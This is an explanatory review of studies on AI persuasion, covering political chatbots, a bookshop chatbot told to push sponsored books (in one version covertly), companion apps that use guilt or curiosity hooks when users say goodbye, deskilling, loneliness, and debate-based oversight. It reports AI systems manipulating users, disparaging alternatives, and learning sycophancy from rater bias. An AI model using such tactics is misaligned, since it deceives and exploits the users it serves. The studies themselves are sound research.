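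A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, people were slightly more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be persuasive. Exposure might be lower in real life, because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and the researchers chose a subject that comes up easily. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data from September 2026 in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

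### Would people talk to a campaign's chatbot?

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact came from a human or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

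On average, people rated their willingness to take part at 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in the UK, and the ratings were about the same for a chatbot as for a human. But they rated the chatbot as less acceptable, by a little over half a point, and thought worse of the organisation that used it. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, so it might reach some people whom canvassers don't. Participants were reacting to a description, and people might behave differently when they receive a real message.

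### How long do the effects last?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the study of expert persuaders, 5 to 10 months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

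The small lasting effect on attitudes suggests that people had not simply been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But because most of the effect fades, a campaign would gain much more from conversations held just before a vote. Suppose 5% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and each conversation moves opinion by 13 points. Average opinion shifts by 0.65 points straight away, but if only 1.9 points per conversation remain months later, the shift is about 0.1 points.

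Even the effect measured immediately after the conversation might be smaller in an election, because participants in these experiments heard a persuader for one side, whereas voters also hear from opponents, journalists and friends. Much of the effect might cancel out if rival campaigns reached the same people with equally persuasive chatbots, but it might not if only one side could afford chatbots or reach voters with them. None of these experiments exposed the same person to opposing chatbots, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain once people heard the other side.

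## Can AI products steer purchases and keep users from leaving?

Shops and apps have customers who have already started talking to their chatbots, whereas a political campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. Two recent projects used marketing research methods to study commercial chatbots. One tested whether a shopping assistant can steer people towards sponsored products, and the other examined what companion apps do when users say goodbye.

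### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built an online shop with 5,495 Kindle books and asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one to receive. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as "sponsored". The sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, so people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

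The researchers made five versions of the shop:

- Search: an ordinary results page with the sponsored books at the top and no label.
- Chat with placement: a chatbot that offered five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally.
- Persuasion: the same chatbot, with instructions to talk people into choosing the sponsored book.
- Labelled persuasion: the same again, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.
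- Disguised persuasion: a chatbot with instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Version of Salvi and colleagues' shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Disguised persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, and the gap of 4.4 points could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade made a large one. If the sales pitch put nobody off a sponsored book, the share of other customers it won over was

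(61.2 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.47

or almost half of those who would otherwise have chosen something else. The researchers used five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them.

The models praised almost every sponsored book and talked down the alternatives. In the unlabelled persuasion version, they attached warnings or caveats to other books far more often than to sponsored ones, and described many of the others flatly, with no reason to read them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Conversations with more of this unequal treatment were more likely to end with the customer choosing a sponsored book, although the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. Provably false praise was rare, so a customer who checked the facts about the recommended book would often have found nothing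 wrong. They would have had to compare the chatbot's descriptions of all five books to see the bias.

### A book or a dollar

People might agree to a recommendation just to end the conversation. To test for this, Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had chosen or swap it for a dollar. This makes the task incentive-compatible, meaning people gain most by choosing what they prefer.

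Between 30% and 39% of people kept their book, with no significant differences between the versions of the shop. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had convinced people, because people who had only given in would have swapped more often.

A less dramatic explanation is that most participants did not much want the book they had picked, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar even though the books cost $7.40 on average. If someone barely cares which of five novels they get, a sales pitch can easily change their choice without making them any more or less likely to keep it. The test also used only one price, so it could not distinguish a book worth $2 to someone from one worth $7. With about 400 people per version, it could have missed a difference of five or six points.

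The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points in the chat with placement, and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search version. Only about 35% had kept a book at first, so a 5-point fall means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. Some may have felt misled, while others may have thought they should reject the book after hearing that the study was about manipulation.

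The researchers could not deliver the e-books and paid participants the retail price instead. They learned of the problem only after collecting the data, so it can't have affected anyone's choice.

### Did people notice, and did the label help?

After shopping, participants said whether they thought the system had steered them and, if so, towards which books. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who suspected no steering. Only 22.3% of people suspected steering in the persuasion version and 14.6% in the disguised one, but those who did usually named the right books.

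Disguising the pitch reduced sponsored choices by about 20 points compared with the undisguised pitch, but it also halved the detection score. Even with the disguise, the chatbot led to 18 points more sponsored choices than the search page.

The label reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so the label may still have had an effect. The researchers tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, so this comparison was not randomised. Even a 12-point reduction would leave the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than placement alone.

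Surprisingly, people who could see the labels scored only 35% on detection. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these participants saw the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have answered that the shop was not biased because it had been open about its sponsors.

The experiment covered one free book and one visit. People spending their own money on a laptop or a pension might be more careful, or they might rely on the chatbot more because the choice is harder. Real advertisers could also promote products that suit each customer, but sponsorship in the experiment was random.

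### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A dark pattern is a design that steers users away from what they intended and towards what serves the provider. A familiar example is an opt-out button that reads "No, I like paying full price". *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied a conversational dark pattern in companion apps, which companies market as friends, partners or confidants. Many of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they earn more when people stay longer.

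The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it was above half in some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

They then ran an audit study, which records how real products behave when someone approaches them in a standard way. They held 200 conversations with each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

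The often-quoted 37% rate of manipulative replies covers five of the six apps: PolyBuzz (59%), Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none, so the rate across all 1,200 farewells was about 31%.

The rate also depends on what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic was to suggest the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say innocently. Without that category, the rate on the five apps would be about 25%.

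An audit can't show why an app behaves as it does. A developer may have written the tactic into the instructions, or the model may have learned it from fiction or from training that rewarded long conversations. On some apps, users also create the characters.

### What the tactics do to users

To measure the effect of the replies, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then sent a farewell. The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones modelled on the audit. People could then leave or continue chatting for up to ten minutes.

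In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and imagined it came from an app they used. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table combines these results with the audit's.

| Reply to a goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' studies | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise |
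|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Hint of something to come | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Physical restraint, in words | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Claim of neediness | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% of the manipulative replies, and the researchers did not test it.

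All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The most effective was the hint: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The paper's summary reports that engagement rose "by up to 14×", which refers to the number of messages. The average rose from 0.23 with the neutral reply to 3.60 with the hint, which is about 16 times as many, or roughly 15 times more. The multiple is large because people sent almost no messages after a neutral reply. The hint kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

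The researchers also asked people how curious, angry and guilty they had felt after the reply, and how keen they had been to continue. They used mediation analysis, which tests whether a tactic changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that people sent short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects.

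This analysis is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomised the replies but not people's feelings, which people rated only after the conversation had ended. Those who had stayed might have inferred that they had been curious. But a further experiment with 1,160 people supports the curiosity explanation. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and had no significant effect on how much people expected to enjoy continuing. The hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. Suspicion may offer some protection, since people who sense manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), the announcement of a talk by De Freitas.

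The more obvious tactics provoked more backlash against the provider. Restraint and neediness made people much more inclined to quit and to criticise the app, and more likely to think that the company deserved to be sued. The hint kept people longest and produced no detectable backlash, so reputation is a poor safeguard against the tactic that works best. These reactions are only stated intentions, from people who had read one exchange with an invented company. Regular users might forgive more, especially if they are attached to the companion. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) mentions earlier research in which about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

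### Combining an audit with an experiment

The audit measured how common the tactics are but not what they do to people. The experiment measured what they do, but the researchers chose how often each one appeared. Together, the two allow a rough estimate of the overall effect. If we weight the extra seconds for each tactic by its frequency in the audit, a manipulative reply adds about 40 seconds. Across the five apps, the average effect per goodbye is then

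0.37 × 40 ≈ 15 seconds

This assumes that users of real apps react as the participants did. It also weights each app equally, although some have far more users than others. The average is small, but people who have long conversations would be affected more, because they say goodbye more often and so encounter the tactics more.

The most common tactic was among the least effective. If developers had tuned their apps purely to delay users' departures, we might expect the hint to be the most common. This mismatch fits the idea that much of the behaviour comes from the models' training or from role-play, though developers may not have tested which tactics work.

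### Is time spent a measure of benefit?

Companies often treat engagement, such as time spent or messages sent, as evidence that people value a product. The farewell experiment shows that this can be misleading, because a company that counts messages would also record replies from people who are trying to leave as success. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. One person asked, "Are you threatening me?" In 75% of the conversations, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they seemed to be replying out of politeness.

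Defenders of these products can reply that nobody forces users to come back, and that people who open an app every evening, and perhaps pay for it, may know better than researchers what is good for them. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* notes that advocates hope companions can reduce loneliness and improve mental health. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that companions reduced loneliness.

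This argument is stronger for some kinds of engagement than for others. Someone who returns the next day has made a new decision to use the app, whereas someone who stays another minute after saying goodbye had already decided to leave, so the extra minute is weak evidence of what they wanted. Even returning can reflect habit or dependence, which researchers can only assess by following people for weeks.

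Better tests would compare people's behaviour with what they say they want when they are not mid-conversation. A researcher could ask users how long they plan to spend on an app, or randomly give some of them a version that says a polite goodbye when they leave, and see whether they come back as often and feel better or worse. Offering users money to give up the app for a week would work like the choice between a book and a dollar. A discrete choice experiment could estimate how much people value a single feature, such as the polite goodbye.

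### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI practices since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It applies only if the choice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban with the same harm requirement covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit the Act's description of manipulation. But an extra minute of chat or an unplanned $7 book is unlikely to count as significant harm, so a regulator would probably need evidence of more serious effects, such as large financial losses or damage to health.

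Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that three American states (New York, California and Hawaii) had laws in force specifically on companion chatbots, and that nine more states' laws would take effect in 2027. All 12 require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Most add protections for minors.

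From 1 January 2027, two of these laws, Oregon's and Washington's, will require providers to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating distress, loneliness or abandonment when a minor wants to leave. Oregon's law also covers other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). Washington's law, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), also covers excessive praise meant to prolong use, statements that discourage breaks, and requests for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going. California's first companion law, in force since January 2026, has no comparable rule, but it requires providers to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break.

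New York goes further in a law signed on 28 October 2026, which also takes effect on 1 January. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars providers from offering minors 12 features, including flattery, emotional appeals and claims to have a personal relationship with the user. Providers must establish that a user is an adult before offering them, and face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Gluck warned that several of the categories are broad or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California passed another law in September 2026, which will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots and require providers to alert parents to a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

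These laws may not cover the most effective tactic in the experiments, in which the companion says it has "one more thing" to tell the user, because the line simulates no distress and arouses no guilt. Washington could perhaps treat it as discouraging a break, but none of the laws clearly forbids it.

The rules on goodbyes also protect only minors, although the experiments showed effects on adults. Because the rules target emotional relationships, they would mostly not apply to a shopping assistant that favours its sponsors. States can use general consumer protection law in such cases. Eight states used it in October 2026 to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

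## What does long use of AI do to skills and relationships?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, which is long enough to see whether someone accepts a wrong answer or stays after a manipulative farewell. But skills fade and attachments form over weeks or years, and first reactions can mislead because novelty wears off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated versions designed to build a relationship 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than versions designed to avoid one. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points.

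Researchers study longer use in two main ways. In a longitudinal trial, they randomly assign people to different kinds or amounts of use and measure them repeatedly. In a before-and-after study, they compare the same people or organisations before and after AI is introduced. These studies can cover months of real work, but without a comparison group, anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result.

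### Help with the tool and ability without it

People can do better with AI and still learn less. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,000 high-school students practise maths with or without GPT-4. Students who used GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. A version of GPT-4 with built-in teaching support largely avoided the loss, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

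Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect within about 15 minutes. In their first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of these people had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give any answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had worked with AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout.

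Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because weak participants could get the AI to answer for them. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people using a short test beforehand, and lost about the same share of each group. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), which was still statistically significant. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, but that difference was significant only in the first experiment.

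People who worked alone had practised on 11 problems, while many of those with the tool had copied the answers. The difference in practice means we can't say that the tool users lost a skill in a quarter of an hour. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, so some people may also have lost patience when the tool disappeared.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't establish that hints are harmless. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, which had also worked without AI. This gap is probably due to self-selection, because people who were good at fractions chose not to use the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a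 study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who had not, but weaker solvers may have asked for help more often.

Using AI does not always harm later unaided performance. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found no harm after the researchers removed the AI, and a modest gain among less educated participants. Its final questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so they could reuse what they had learned from the AI, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants had to solve new problems.

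### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine. The best-known evidence of it comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

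The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% in relative terms. Bengio and colleagues described this result as "approximately 6% lower".

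The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect, but the records lacked a reason for more than a third of the examinations. The detection rate also fell most, by 12 percentage points, at the centre where it had started highest. If that centre's early results were partly luck, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

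A comparison with centres that had no AI would have helped. If their detection rate had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, AI could explain only about 2 percentage points of the 6-point fall.

On days when the tool was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate before the tool was introduced. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had declined so much that the tool could not make up for it. Randomised trials usually find that doctors detect more with AI than without it, but Budzyń and colleagues point out that such trials could miss a decline, because doctors who use AI on some patients may already have become worse at examining the others without it.

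Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
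|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the tool was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

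Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The size of the growths may also matter. The Norwegian study excluded the smallest ones, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over about a year and a half could have hidden a loss of skill.

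Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. This evidence justifies monitoring how well doctors perform without AI, but it isn't enough to conclude that AI generally makes experts worse.

### Which lost skills matter for safety?

Losing a skill does little harm if a reliable tool always does the job. It matters more if people have to take over when the tool fails. Suppose a tool improves detection by some amount when it is running, but doctors' unaided detection falls. Patients benefit on average if the tool is available for more than this share of examinations:

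break-even availability = unaided loss / (gain with tool + unaided loss)

With the tool, the doctors' rate is 8 points above its original level, and without it, 6 points below, so they break even if the tool is available 6/14 of the time, or about 43%. A hospital whose tool fails two days a year would gain far more than it lost. But the average is a poor guide if failures come at the worst times. If an autopilot hands back control mainly in bad weather, pilots must rely on their own skill when flying is hardest.

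People also need expertise to check a system's work while it is running. Losing this expertise is harder to notice, because a plausible wrong answer is less obvious than an outage. Beginners may be most at risk, since they may never acquire the skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers who had AI while working with an unfamiliar software library ended up understanding it less well than those without AI. They would then be less able to review AI-written code that used the library. The experiment did not establish that the effect lasts.

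### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

Long use may also change how people relate to AI and to each other. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

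Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use (excessive or compulsive use that causes harm) and emotional dependence (feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it).

In the current version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The first version reported that, after adjusting for time spent, people with voice chatbots ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. That adjustment can mislead because the voices made people talk for longer. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice, so comparing people who spent six minutes a day partly compares unusually keen text users with typical voice users.

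People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use beyond the daily minimum, so this correlation does not show that heavier use caused the problems.

Suppose ten people start the month with a loneliness score of 2, and the chatbot has no effect on any of them. Five go through a break-up in the second week. Their scores rise to 3, and because their evenings are now empty, they chat for 12 minutes a day. The others stay at 2 and chat for 4 minutes a day. The heavier users end the month lonelier, but the break-ups caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The figures would look the same if long chats had made five people lonelier by keeping them from seeing their friends. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and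 colleagues did, can't separate the two explanations, because all ten people started with the same score.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every participant had a chatbot, so this could reflect the time of year.

### What happens when people stop?

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning how much people use AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block access.

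Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 among the 442 people who replied. The two-week group also met more people in person. The groups did not differ significantly in mood or wider well-being.

About four-fifths of participants had used AI for social purposes at some point, but this was rarely their main use. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, and 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked family or colleagues for help with things like recipes. An assistant might therefore reduce contact between people even if they use it mainly for practical tasks.

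Fang and colleagues found that heavier users were lonelier. If heavy use caused much of that loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern. This makes it more likely that lonelier people chose to use AI more. However, people who had been using ChatGPT for longer did benefit more from stopping.

The effects were small. Participants knew they were giving up AI, so some may have planned more time with friends. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, though the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this difference. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, an offer that people who depend heavily on AI might refuse.

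### Attachment without much benefit

Kirk and colleagues altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, each by about 6 points out of 100. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, while the warmest version put people off. After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

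About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder about parting from it, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. Developers who collect ratings after a single conversation would miss this and would overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot a month later. The researchers also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the models had become steadily more relationship-seeking.

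Other trials of AI companions have had mixed results. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial that small could easily miss an effect the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found. In another experiment, texting a random stranger reduced loneliness more than talking to a supportive chatbot, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

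*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest follow-up, is an observational study that surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. But people whose social lives had shrunk for other reasons may have kept using the app, while those who had made new friends may have stopped. Almost two-thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

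## Can people reliably judge and supervise AI systems?

Losing a skill is most dangerous when the person is supposed to be checking an AI system. AI safety depends on human judgement in two places. During training, developers adjust a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. During use, someone reviews the system's outputs or approves its actions, as Sarah was meant to do with the applicants' scores. A reviewer's mistake lets one bad output through, but raters' repeated mistakes can affect every answer the model gives later.

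Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to people's judgements of AI systems. They name five weaknesses in these judgements: bias, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would otherwise have happened, and too little expertise to verify an answer.

### How raters' errors get into a model

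Adding raters to a majority vote cancels out random errors, but it makes the vote more likely to repeat an error that most raters share. Suppose raters compare a right and a wrong answer to a medical question. If they are merely careless, each might pick the wrong answer 30% of the time. A majority of 11 raters would then be wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost never. But if the wrong answer is better written and each rater has a 60% chance of preferring it, a majority of 11 would be wrong about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

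Developers usually train models on individual comparisons, not votes, but the effect is similar because the model learns which kinds of answer tend to win. If raters favour confident wording, the model can score better by sounding confident on every question, including those it gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes this as rewarding behaviour that "looks good" without being good. Sycophancy is one example. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users also prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical, so their ratings are a poor measure of how well they supervise a system.

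Even when errors are random, developers need more ratings to average them out. Random errors can also lead a model to exaggerate a small bias, as Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces showed.

People can correct some errors of judgement later, when a prediction fails or a program crashes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that science has progressed despite much poor judgement because later work exposed the mistakes. Safety researchers may not find their mistakes in time. If people wrongly approve an optimistic safety assessment, a company could release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

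### Irving and Askell's case for experiments on people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell started from the fact that nobody can write down human values as a set of rules. Developers therefore ask people many questions and train systems on the answers. Only technical problems would remain if people always answered accurately, but their answers depend on their knowledge, their biases and how the question is asked. Researchers have to run tests with people to find out which way of asking produces the best answers, because better algorithms can't reveal this.

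Irving and Askell focused on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. In one of their examples, the systems disagree about whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. The system arguing for Alaska objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport but can still follow the argument.

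Debate helps only if judges find honest arguments more convincing than dishonest ones. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct judges' biases if the judges were above some threshold of ability, but that otherwise the AI systems would learn to win by appealing to those biases. Nobody knew whether people were above that threshold.

AI systems in 2019 could not hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Researchers would choose a question that they and the debaters knew the answer to but the judge did not, and would tell one debater to argue for a false answer. The debaters would need practice, because an honest debater might beat an unskilled liar but lose to a skilled one.

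The researchers had tried debate informally. In one game, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on the photograph and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each debater. The honest debater usually won. In a debate about theoretical computer science, however, the judge, a layperson who had been present throughout, believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions.

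### What later debates found

In OpenAI's 2020 trials with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find, according to the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science*. Later results depended on the set-up. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate, but that in 2023 debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge.

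By 2025, AI systems could play the debaters. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random, an arrangement known as consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a consultant went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

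The consultant argued for the truth only about half the time. From the published results, we can calculate that judges ended up right in 83.9% of sessions when it argued for the truth and 37.4% when it argued for a falsehood. If *p* is the share of sessions in which the consultant is right, the expected accuracy in per cent is

37.4 + 46.5*p*

which reaches debate's 70.1% when *p* is about 0.70. If people relied on it to the same extent, a single adviser that was right more than 70% of the time would have helped them more than the debate did. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody can assume that the system is usually right, which is the case that worries safety researchers.

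Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people, who judged claims about subjects most of them knew little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person judged a single case. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no reliable difference.

The gain is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between the two options would be right half the time. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 68% for their final accuracy. Debate evidently led some people to drop false beliefs, but we can't be sure that it made the judges more accurate than chance.

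### Can groups and fact-checking improve ratings?

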